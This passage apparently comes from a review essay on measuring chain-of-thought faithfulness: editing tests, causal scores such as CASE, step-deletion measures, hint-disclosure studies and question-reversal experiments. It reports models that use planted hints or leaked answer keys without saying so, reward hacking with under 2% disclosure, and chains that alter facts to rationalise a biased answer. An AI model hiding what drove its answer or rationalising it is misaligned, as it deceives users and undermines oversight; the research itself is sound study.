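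On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 90.8% with this method and used an average of 144 tokens per problem. With a worded chain and comparable training, the same model scored 92.6% but used 1,671 tokens, 11.6 times as many. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the abstract version scored 58.8 and used about a quarter as many tokens as the worded version, which scored 58.1. Ramji and colleagues turned off Qwen3's built-in thinking mode in all these tests, so the worded chains were not the longest the model can write.

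The token counts include the response as well as the chain, which matters on harder problems. On the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong school students, the abstract version scored 24.4% with 3,438 tokens per problem, and the worded version scored 25.6% with 9,343. The abstract chain can't exceed 128 tokens, so more than 3,300 of those 3,438 tokens were ordinary text in the response, where the model presumably did much of its work.

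It is also unclear how much the abstract tokens add. A rival method gradually removes the steps of the model's worded chain during training until the model responds without them. On MATH-500, this method reached 88.6% with 169 tokens, while the abstract method before reinforcement learning reached 88.0% with 173. The abstract method's later advantage may come from reinforcement learning, which the rival method did not receive. Identical pause tokens did worse, at 78.6%, below the original model's 82.4%. But the original model wrote about 1,200 tokens per problem, so this result does not show how filler compares with having no intermediate tokens.

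To test whether the order of the abstract tokens matters, Ramji and colleagues had the model write a chain, shuffled it, and then let the model respond. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell 7.8 points, from 90.6% to 82.8%. Before reinforcement learning, it fell only 4.2 points, so the model became more sensitive to order with training. With chains written in words, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.6%. These falls are not directly comparable, because the researchers shuffled single tokens in the abstract chains but whole lines in the worded ones.

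Ramji and colleagues take the result as evidence that the model combines abstract tokens in a language-like way. It does suggest that the response depends on the chain, which is implicit in the definition. However, a shuffled sequence is unlike anything in the model's training data, and that alone could lower accuracy. A better control would replace the chain with a normal one from a different problem, as in the maze experiments. If accuracy fell just as far, the tokens would have to carry information about the particular problem.

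Such a chain meets the definition's requirement for intermediate tokens, and the effect of shuffling them is some evidence of structure. It is harder to show that the chain is coherent or follows the structure of the domain, because nobody can say whether TOKEN_F follows from TOKEN_C, or which geometric relation either token stands for. The definition does not require the chain to be in English, though. A formal proof qualifies even though most people can't read it, because its symbols have fixed meanings that a program can apply.

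An abstract chain would qualify in the same way if researchers found a stable translation of its tokens. For example, one token might regularly appear where a worded solution splits a problem into cases, and replacing it might change the answer in the way that failing to split would. If researchers translated enough tokens like this, a checker could test the steps against the domain. They would have to fix the translation in advance and try it on new problems, because with enough freedom they could read a sensible argument into almost any sequence. Ramji and colleagues found that the model uses a few tokens very often and most of them rarely, roughly as people use words. That pattern is compatible with a language, but it does not provide a translation. Until someone finds one, an abstract chain can meet the definition's requirement that the answer depend on the steps, but we can't tell whether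 the steps are coherent or fit the domain.

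## Editing the chain to test whether it drives the answer

A researcher can test whether a chain influences the answer by editing the chain and having the model answer again. A different answer shows that the text of the chain can affect the answer. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the edit, corrected it, or been able to answer without the chain.

### Two routes from the question to the answer

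A causal graph uses arrows to show what directly affects what. With *q* for the question, *c* for the chain and *a* for the answer, a model that writes a chain has two routes:

$$q \rightarrow c \rightarrow a \qquad \text{and} \qquad q \rightarrow a$$

The second route exists because the question is still in the text when the model answers. In the earlier medical example, the doctor's line determined what the model answered whatever the chain said, so only the second route affected the answer.

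Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, define a faithful chain as one that leaves only the first route:

$$p(a \mid q, c) = p(a \mid c)$$

A chain that ends with the answer can easily meet this condition. But the condition is too strict for some tasks. If the task is to say whether a statement is true, the model may still need the statement even after the chain has established all the relevant facts.

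The model computes its answer from the text alone, so if a researcher substitutes another chain *c*′, the model answers exactly as it would if it had written *c*′ itself. This makes a hidden third factor that affects both the chain and the answer less of a worry than in many experiments. The difficulty is in choosing *c*′, because the same model can seem to rely on its chain with some substitutes but not others. Possible substitutes include a row of dots, a chain with one wrong number, and an argument for a different answer.

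### Four edits and their original results

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests four edits to the chain of thought of a 175-billion-parameter assistant. The table applies them to the earlier problem, in which Maya buys three boxes of 12 pens, gives away 10, splits the rest with her brother and keeps 13.

| Edit | What happens to the pens chain | If the result stays the same | If the result changes |
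|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | The researcher cuts the chain after "Together they hold 36" | The later steps were not needed | The later steps affected the answer |
| Adding a mistake | Step 3 becomes "leaves 28", and the model writes the rest | The model ignored or repaired the mistake | The answer depends on the chain |
| Paraphrasing | Another model rewords the first steps | The exact wording carried no hidden information | The wording mattered, or the paraphrase lost something |
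| Filler | Dots replace all five steps | The content was not needed | The content was needed, or the dots confused the model |

For the first two edits, the "result" is the model's answer. An unchanged answer suggests that the steps were post hoc, meaning the model wrote them after settling on its conclusion. For the other two, Lanham and colleagues compared accuracy. The paraphrasing model did not see the question, so it could not add helpful information. It reworded only the beginning because the last steps usually state the answer.

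The score for the first two tests is the area over a curve. It is zero if the answer always matches the original, wherever the edit falls, and rises as more edits change the answer.

| Questions | Early answering | Adding a mistake | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
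| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

How much the answer depended on the chain varied widely between tasks, and depending on it did not always help much. On LogiQA the chain often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only about one point, so it must have turned nearly as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. Paraphrasing the chain made little difference. Replacing it with filler did not raise accuracy, although some later models do gain a little from filler.

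The tests remain more useful than these scores, which are now mainly of historical interest. The chains averaged four sentences, and the model predates the training that produced today's reasoning models.

### Four scores that can disagree

Wang and colleagues use two of these tests and two measures from earlier work on causal effects. Let *a*(*q*, *c*) be the model's answer to question *q* after chain *c*, and let *a*ᵢ be its original answer to the *i*-th of *M* questions. The filler score is the share of answers that change when "…" replaces the chain:

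$$\text{FT} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[a(q_i, \text{…}) \neq a_i\big]$$

For early answering, the researcher asks for an answer after the first *k* sentences, from *k* = 0 up to the full chain. A curve has the value 1 where this answer matches the original and 0 where it does not. If *A*ᵢ is the area under the curve, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{EA} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} (1 - A_i)$$

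The controlled indirect effect keeps the question and changes the chain. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, writes the replacement *c*′:

$$\text{CIE} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[a(q_i, c_i') \neq a_i\big]$$

The controlled direct effect keeps the chain and changes the question to *q*′:

$$\text{CDE} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[a(q_i', c_i) \neq a_i\big]$$

Wang and colleagues count high values of the first three, and low values of the last, as faithful. In an invented example, a model gets 100 questions, each followed by a chain of four sentences. It can already answer 70 of them without the chain. For the other 30, it reaches its final answer only with the whole chain.

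| Invented data | Known answers (70) | Answers that need the chain (30) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler changes the answer | 0 | 30 | FT = 0.30 |
| Average area over the curve | 0 | 0.875 | EA = 0.26 |
| A replacement chain changes the answer | 66 | 29 | CIE = 0.95 |
| A replacement question changes the answer | 27 | 3 | CDE = 0.30 |

(The 0.875 assumes straight lines between the points of the curve, which leave an area of 0.125 under its last segment.)

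Using only filler would suggest that the answer depends on the chain in 30% of cases, while using only replacement chains would suggest 95%. The filler test measures how often the model needs its own chain, and the replacement test measures how often another chain can change the answer the model would otherwise give. A replacement chain that supports another answer probably also states it near the end, so the model may only be copying that line.

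Scores from real models can disagree even more. On ARC-Easy, Llama-3.1-8B had a filler score of 0.042 and a replacement-chain score of 0.962 before any special training. Wang and colleagues combine the four scores into one, the fourth root of FT × EA × CIE × (1 − CDE). For the invented model this gives 0.48, which doesn't show that the four scores disagree.

The direct effect can also count a correct answer as a shortcut. Suppose the new question says Maya bought four boxes, while the chain still says three. A model that answers 13 has followed its chain and counts as faithful. A model that detects the mismatch and answers 19, which is correct for four boxes, counts as having taken a shortcut, even though most users would prefer that model.

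### What CASE changed

CASE is also a method for making models rely on their chains. It fine-tunes a model on ordinary chains and on three altered sets of examples:

- The question stays the same, but the chain argues for a wrong answer, which becomes the training target.
- The question gains a misleading line such as "An MIT professor believes the answer is B", but the chain and answer stay the same.
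- The question is missing, and the model has to answer from the chain.

On the altered sets, training adjusts only the answer, so the model does not learn to write misleading chains. When the trained model is used, a mask prevents its answer tokens from attending to the question, though they can still attend to the answer options.

Wang and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, using 500 questions from each. CASE had the best combined score for all 12 pairs of model and benchmark. Its score was on average 37% above that of the strongest rival method, and its accuracy was about the same. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge show where the gain came from.

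| Version | Accuracy | FT | EA | CIE | CDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.2% | 0.136 | 0.087 | 0.972 | 0.324 |
| Training only | 88.8% | 0.140 | 0.092 | 0.998 | 0.188 |
| Mask only | 84.4% | 0.560 | 0.295 | 0.978 | 0.028 |
| Training and mask | 86.8% | 0.624 | 0.292 | 0.984 | 0.008 |

Training made the model less sensitive to changes in the question but barely affected the filler and early-answering scores. The mask raised those scores, which was almost inevitable because a masked model has neither the question nor the steps when dots replace the chain. If it guessed among four options, about 75% of its answers would change. The mask therefore creates a different system that has to use its chain, so the higher scores are not evidence that the original model used its own.

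The accuracy figures are more informative. With the mask alone, accuracy fell by less than two points, so the chain positions held nearly everything the model needed. But the model computed its activations at those positions after reading the question, so the activations may hold more than the words express. In another test, Wang and colleagues deleted the question before the trained model answered, and accuracy was still 85.6%. Changing the question still changed 18% of the answers even though the model could no longer see it, so that score evidently reflects something besides the direct route.

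Results were mixed on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions. The mask covered only 80% of each question's tokens, because hiding them all would hide the statement to judge. The direct effect then got worse for two of the three models. For Llama, training without the mask raised accuracy from 60.8% to 71.8%. The replacement-chain score rose from 0.612 to 0.992, indicating much more reliance on the chain, but the filler score fell from 0.708 to 0.326, indicating much less.

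### Removing one step at a time

A score for the whole chain cannot show which steps matter. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, delete one sentence at a time and ask the model for the answer again. They define necessity as the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. They also show the model each sentence by itself, and define sufficiency as the share of sentences that still produce the original answer. Their score for a chain is necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

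They tested 16 models on up to six tasks. The table gives percentages for classifying film reviews as positive or negative and for GSM8K's school arithmetic problems.

| Model | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Necessity, arithmetic | Sufficiency, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
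| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

Basu and Chakraborty call the first two models' chains "decorative" and the last two models' reasoning "genuine", and attribute the difference to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. But the figures for o4-mini are hard to believe. The prompt for the sufficiency test includes the review, so a model could classify it without a chain, and guessing would match the original answer about half the time. A rate of 1.6% suggests that o4-mini often returned no usable answer and that the program counted this as a change. Similarly, Kimi-K2.5 scored 3% on the reviews when it answered without a chain, far below the 50% that guessing would give.

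Basu and Chakraborty had already found one error of this kind. On a news classification task, a faulty parser gave Claude Opus a necessity of 73%, which fell to 3.5% after they corrected the parser. The same problem may affect CASE, where dots changed 99.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers on true-or-false questions. A simple safeguard is to report missing answers separately and compare every score with what guessing would produce. Lanham and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing the model's probabilities for the answer letters, but many commercial services do not provide these.

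The low necessity scores are more plausible, but they do not show that the chains have no effect on the answer. In one example, GPT-5.4 uses five sentences to explain why the review "very, very slow" is negative, and they all make roughly the same point, so deleting one could hardly change the answer. When Basu and Chakraborty wrote artificial reviews with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, necessity rose from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus and from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Both models relied more on individual sentences when those sentences made different points.

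### Resampling a step, or erasing it from the weights

Instead of deleting a sentence, a researcher can have the model write a new one. The researcher cuts the chain just before step *i* and lets the model continue many times, then compares the answers with those from continuations that keep the original step. The simplest measure is

$$\text{importance}_i = \big|\,P(a \mid q, s_1, \dots, s_i) - P(a \mid q, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})\,\big|$$

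where *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the steps and *a* is the original answer. If 96 of 100 continuations reach 13 after "leaves 26", and 90 of 100 reach it when the model writes a new third step, the importance is 0.06. Many of the new sentences will repeat the old one in other words, so a stricter comparison would use only those that differ in meaning.

*Thought Anchors* (2025), by Bogdan, Macar, Nanda and Conmy, uses 100 continuations in this way. According to Basu and Chakraborty, it identifies sentences that plan the work or turn back from a failed attempt. Such sentences can matter a great deal without containing any of the calculation, so a check of the arithmetic would miss them. The method takes a lot of computation, since a chain of 200 sentences needs 20,000 continuations. It is also noisy, because with 100 continuations on each side, chance alone could easily produce the difference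 between 96 and 90.

In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek and colleagues (2025) adjust the model's weights to erase the content of one step, instead of editing the text, and then check whether the answer changes. For the medical question, they might erase the fact that failing kidneys make too little erythropoietin. If the model then names a different complication, its original answer probably depended on that fact or something closely tied to it.

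Erasing a fact from a model's weights tests a different link from deleting a sentence from its chain. A model can use a fact from its weights without reading the sentence that states it, or use a number from its chain that was never in its weights. Erasing a fact can also damage neighbouring knowledge, so the researcher has to check that answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

### Where the "reasoning horizon" comes from

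Basu and Chakraborty also cite a "reasoning horizon" at 70–85% of a chain's length, after which the steps supposedly stop influencing the answer. The claim comes from Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (a different group from the Ye and colleagues who trained a model on arithmetic problems). They corrupt one step, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", and delete everything after it. Then they measure the margin *m*, which is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its highest score for any other token:

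$$\text{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}$$

The result is 75 if the margin falls from 8 to 2, and −25 if it rises from 8 to 10. Ye and colleagues first divide each margin by a constant for the model to make models comparable, but the constant cancels out of this formula. The horizon is the step with the highest average, excluding the first step.

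They tested three models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 examples from each of three tasks. The table shows the step at which each model peaked and that step's position in the chain as a percentage.

| Task | Steps | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 8 | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
| Matching brackets | 12 | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
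| Logical deduction (PrOntoQA) | 16 | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine peaks lie between 70% and 85%. Two are at the last step, so there are no later steps that could have lost influence. The paper's text also gives the arithmetic chains six steps where the table has eight, and it swaps two models' scores on PrOntoQA.

More basically, some step always has the highest average, so finding a peak does not show that influence stops there. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that cutting the chain mixes two effects. A low score at step 7 could mean that the model does not use step 7, or that the first six steps were already enough. They suggest replacing the step and keeping the rest of the chain. Until someone does that, these results are poor support for the paper's proposal to delete the last 15–30% of a chain.

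The most surprising score was on PrOntoQA. Gemma answered 99% of questions correctly but averaged −52.5, which means that corrupted chains made it more confident in the right answer. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma's chain merely rationalises an answer it has already computed. The edit may offer a simpler explanation. Their sample corruption changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", and a negative sentence could push a model towards "False", which is the correct answer to the only PrOntoQA question printed in the paper.

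### Why an edit can mislead

An edited chain is often text that the model would not have written, so the answer may change because the text is strange rather than because a step was lost. Repeated dots are especially unusual, so *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole chain with a single "...", citing evidence from Zaman and Srivastava that non-repeating filler gives more reliable measurements. Ye and colleagues instead discard edits that are too improbable under the model. On arithmetic, they keep an edit only if the edited text's perplexity, which is higher for less probable text, is at most 1.5 times the original's. This removes the oddest edits, but "15 × 2 = 32" can pass the filter even though a competent model would almost never write it.

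Paraphrasing is a useful control for the same problem. If a harmless rewording changes the answer as often as a mistake does, the disturbance from editing the text matters more than the change in meaning. Resampling goes further because the model writes every replacement itself, but the researcher can't choose what changes. If the model writes "leaves 26" every time, resampling gives that step an importance of zero and never tests what would happen after "leaves 28".

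A capable model can also correct a planted error. In the mistake test of Lanham and colleagues, the model continues the chain after the error, so it could write "leaves 28. No, it leaves 26" and still reach 13. The test would give it the same score as a model that ignored the step. Asking for the answer immediately after the error prevents a written correction, but the model can still work out 36 − 10 internally. Where the chain does continue, it is better to read the continuation and count written corrections separately, although this misses any corrections the model makes internally.

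Redundancy can hide a step's effect even in the five steps about the pens. Step 3 is "Giving 10 to the school leaves 26", and step 4 is "Two people share the 26 equally". Deleting step 3 changes nothing because step 4 repeats the number. Removing steps in groups would reveal the dependence, but five steps already have 31 possible groups, and 20 steps have more than a million. The True Thinking Score, a measure that Basu and Chakraborty describe, is a compromise that needs only two tests per step, one with the rest of the chain intact and one with the rest disturbed. If the 26 in step 4 is also garbled, step 3 becomes important. The second test helps with simple repetition, but it again depends on unnatural text.

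Basu and Chakraborty try to rule out redundancy with an argument instead. They reason that if a model has *k* separate routes to the answer, removing one step can disrupt at most 1/*k* of them, so necessity is at most 1/*k*. They conclude from GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% that it would need at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But the inequality implies *k* ≤ 1,000, not *k* ≥ 1,000. Two routes are enough to explain the low necessity, because if either one leads to the answer by itself, removing a single step never changes the answer.

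The model may also be able to answer correctly without its chain, as with the 70 easy questions in the invented example. The most dependable remedy is to use questions that the model gets wrong when it writes no chain, so that its no-chain capability cannot explain a right answer. But the results then apply only to such questions, and standard benchmarks contain few of them for a strong model.

Differences in what models already know also distort comparisons between them. Lanham and colleagues found that a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a chain more often than a model with 175 billion did on seven of eight tasks, and concluded that more capable models produce less faithful chains. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the test on three families of open models and found a similar trend in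 Llama 2. However, some small models gave the same answer with and without a chain only because they favoured one answer letter.

To correct for this, they shuffle the answer options and measure how often the model picks the same letter as before:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{share of answers that are the same with and without a chain}}{\text{share of letters that stay the same after shuffling}}$$

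A model that always answers "A" scores 1/1 = 1. An accurate model might give the same answer with and without a chain 95% of the time. When the four options are shuffled, its answer follows the correct option, so it keeps the same letter only about 25% of the time. Its score is 0.95/0.25 = 3.8, and a higher score means the model is rated less faithful.

The correction works for letter bias, but accuracy then explained 74% of the variation in the scores (*R*² = 0.74), up from 2.5%. Bentham and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that the measure captures faithfulness at all. Part of the correlation is probably built into the correction, though, because it divides by a smaller number for accurate models. Their warning still applies to the simpler test, since a model that can solve a problem without a chain will often give the same answer after one, whether or not the chain is a good account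 of its reasoning. It would be fairer to compare reliance on the chain between models that are equally capable without one.

### Reliance, truth and completeness

A chain can be true even when the model's answer depends little on it. Suppose that, for the patient with diabetes and anaemia, a model answers "kidney disease" however a researcher edits its chain, because it has often seen the three conditions mentioned together. Every sentence about the kidneys and erythropoietin can still be true, and a doctor could use the chain to check the diagnosis. The chain may even describe the model's computation correctly, since the model could have gone from diabetes to kidney disease to anaemia internally before writing out the same steps. Lanham and colleagues also accept that post hoc reasoning can be faithful.

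Even when the model's answer depends heavily on its chain, the chain may omit something that influenced the answer. For example, the referring doctor's line in the prompt can affect the answer by changing which chain the model writes. In an invented example, the model writes a kidney chain in 95 of 100 trials where the doctor suspects the kidneys, and a thyroid chain in 90 of 100 trials where the doctor suspects the thyroid. It always gives the answer that its chain supports, but no chain mentions the doctor.

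The answer changes every time a researcher replaces a kidney chain with a thyroid chain, but never when the researcher keeps the chain and changes the doctor's line. So CIE is 1, CDE is 0, and the model satisfies Wang and colleagues' equation for faithfulness. Yet the doctor's line largely determined which chain the model wrote. These tests edit a chain that already exists, so they cannot show what led the model to write it. To find that out, a researcher has to change the prompt before the model starts writing and check whether the new chain mentions the change.

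## Whether the chain discloses what moved the answer

Researchers usually test disclosure by adding a hint to the prompt and checking whether the chain mentions it.

### Asking a question with and without a hint

A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with an added hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the answer changes from A to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researcher checks whether the second chain mentions the professor. The researcher excludes questions on which the answer stays the same, because the hint had no visible influence to disclose.

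The disclosure rate is therefore a conditional probability. If *h* is the hinted option, *a* the answer without the hint and *a*ₕ the answer with it, then

$$D = P(\text{chain mentions the hint} \mid a \neq h,\; a_h = h)$$

Some answers would have moved to the hinted option anyway, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. A chain has no reason to mention a hint that made no difference, so these cases lower the rate unfairly. Answers that move to an option the hint did not favour give an estimate of how common such changes are. Let *p* be the share of answers that move to the hinted option, *q* the share that move to any other option, and *n* the number of options. If chance favours no option, then

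$$D_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{D}{1 - \dfrac{q}{(n-2)\,p}}$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each, and the hint always points to an option it did not choose. With the hint, 200 answers move to the hinted option and 40 move to one of the other two. Of the chains behind those 200 answers, 90 mention the hint, so the raw disclosure rate is 45%. Chance moved 40 answers to two options, so it probably moved about 20 to the hinted option. That leaves about 180 changes caused by the hint, and the corrected rate is 90/180 = 50%.

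When the hint points to the correct answer, a model is more likely to switch to that option by chance than to the others. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 difficult science questions without any hint. It got 52 wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. If a hint to the correct answer had raised that 16 to 32, half of the changes would have happened without it. A model that mentioned the hint every time it mattered would then score only 50%. METR notes that Anthropic's correction does not solve this problem because it assumes guesses are spread evenly across the options.

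### The first results

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern, or an answer attributed to an authority. The features systematically influenced models' answers on difficult benchmark tasks, but the chains never mentioned them.

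The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* treats this as evidence against the simple graph in which a question affects the answer only through the chain. It argues that the feature changed the answer while the chains stayed roughly constant. But chains that all leave out the feature can still support different answers. The feature may have changed the argument in the chain, which then changed the answer, in which case the simple graph would be right.

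Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six types of hint: an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, a visual pattern, an answer in the question's metadata, a leaked grading rule, and an answer obtained through unauthorised access to a system. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The chains that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

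Further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers improved disclosure a little, but the gains then levelled off. Chen and colleagues also studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developers did not intend, here by using the hints. Training made the models use the hints more, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young concludes from this that rewarding outcomes "actively decouples" what a model does from what its chain states. But a disclosure rate that stays below 2% shows only that this training did not produce disclosure. This is expected, since a reward for the final answer is the same whether or not the chain mentions where the answer came from. To show that training removed disclosure, Young would need a rate that started higher and fell.

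### Twelve open models and two ways of judging

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The test used 300 exam questions from MMLU and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, so a model that got a question right on its second attempt could not count as influenced. In 10,276 cases, one of the five hints written as text changed the model's answer to the hinted option.

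Two systems then judged whether each chain acknowledged the hint. The first, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the chain depended on the hint to reach its answer. The second searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor said", then passed only the remaining chains to a panel of three language models.

| Hint | Cases | Disclosure, Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure, phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
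| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata list it | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Young's conclusion that models disclose social pressure least and rule-breaking most holds in the Sonnet column, but in the other column the professor's opinion has the highest disclosure rate. The likely reason is that many chains mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds. A phrase search counts such a chain as disclosure, while a judge that looks for dependence on the hint may not. In a companion analysis that Young cites, agreement between classifiers on these hints was as low as 0.06,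 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The average also depends on which hints worked. The last two hints account for 59% of the cases and have the highest rates in the Sonnet column. If the five hints counted equally, the average would be 63.3%.

As judged by Sonnet, disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses for each token explained only 7% of the variation. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the 39% in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the difference could be due to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a more generous judge. Because the studies differ so much, neither figure can be treated as R1's general disclosure rate.

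Young also searched for hint-related keywords in the chains and final answers. The keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but a final answer can be a single letter or a short justification, which would leave out most of what is in a chain anyway. Still, users who read only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

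### A question and its reversal

Planted hints are artificial, and a model may treat them differently from ordinary text. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without planted hints. They used 4,834 pairs of questions on topics such as the locations of places and the release dates of films. In each pair, one question asks whether X is greater than Y, and the other, asked separately, whether Y is greater than X. They removed ambiguous pairs, so a model that gives the same answer to both questions contradicts itself.

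In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat. It placed the river in India and the salt flat in Argentina, compared the hemispheres, and correctly answered "no". When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it placed them in the same countries but wrote in its chain that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places so far apart, and incorrectly answered "no" again. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered "no" to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63%.

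A model can contradict itself by chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and counted a pair only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of that type, such as which of two books is shorter, the share of "yes" answers was at least 5 points away from 50%.
- The question with the lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against this bias.

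GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, with 13.49% of pairs meeting all three conditions. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, limited to 1,024 thinking tokens, had two such pairs, or 0.04%. These rates depend much less on the judge than Young's do, because the judge only had to decide whether each response supported "yes" or "no". A second, stronger judge agreed with the first on 99.3% of responses.

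These small percentages and the disclosure rates above have different denominators, so comparing them does not show that chains are far more honest without planted hints. A hint test counts only cases in which the hint changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all pairs, including the great majority in which the bias did not decide the answer. A rate of 0.04% shows that such a bias rarely decided Claude's answers, but it does not measure how often Claude would mention the bias when it did decide the answer.

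The contradictions could also arise because changing the word order changes which facts the model recalls, and the chain then follows those facts to its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this possible but less likely. In some pairs, the model keeps its facts the same for one version of the question and alters them for the other, always to support its preferred answer. For example, it may give a film different release dates in the two chains. They also found signs of the bias in the model's activations before the chain began. These findings make rationalisation more plausible, but the researchers say they do not establish the direction of cause and effect.

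Each chain in such a pair can look coherent by itself, so a reader can see the problem only by reading both. Someone who asks a single question has no reason to do that.

### If a factor was decisive, changing it should matter

A hint test looks for a cause that the chain leaves out. The opposite check takes a cause that the chain names and tests whether it mattered. Pres, Li, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, include this check in a general framework that compares a model's responses to related inputs. The researcher finds a factor that the chain calls decisive, changes that factor in the prompt and asks again. With *a* for the first answer and *a*′ for the answer to the changed prompt, the score is

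$$\phi = \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the chain explains the relation between } a \text{ and } a'\big] - 1$$

which is 0 if the model behaves as its chain implies and −1 if it does not.

Suppose the chain for the medical question includes the claim that kidney disease best explains the anaemia because the patient has had diabetes for many years. A researcher removes the diabetes from the patient's history. If the model then names another cause, its behaviour fits its chain. If it still answers "kidney disease", the diabetes was probably not decisive.

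The check only works if the chain makes a definite claim about what the answer depends on. If the patient also has high blood pressure, which can damage the kidneys too, the answer could reasonably stay the same without the diabetes. A chain that lists both conditions doesn't imply that the answer would change if one were removed. A chain can also pass the check while omitting something else that affected the answer. If the model answers "kidney disease" only when given both the diabetes and the doctor's suspicion, removing the diabetes will change the answer, and the chain will score 0 even if it doesn't mention the doctor.

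Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, avoid having to pick out the decisive factor. They give a second language model, the simulator, the original question *x*, the chain *r* and the answer *y*. The simulator has to predict what the first model will answer to a changed question *x*′:

$$F = \mathbf{1}\big[g(x, r, y, x') = y'\big]$$

Here *g* is the simulator's prediction and *y*′ is the first model's actual answer to the changed question. The simulator also makes a prediction without the chain. The chain was helpful if the simulator is right only with it, and misleading if the simulator is right only without it.

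The model that gives whatever diagnosis the doctor suspects writes only about physiology in its chain. In the changed prompt, the doctor suspects thyroid disease. A simulator that relies on the chain will predict "kidney disease" again, since the patient's physiology is the same, but the model will answer "thyroid disease", so *F* = 0. If the model had written that the doctor's opinion determined its answer, the simulator could have predicted the change.

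A chain that always blamed the hint would catch every real influence, but it would also report many false ones. For hints, Hase and Potts therefore use the geometric mean of two rates:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{TPR} \times (1 - \text{FPR})}$$

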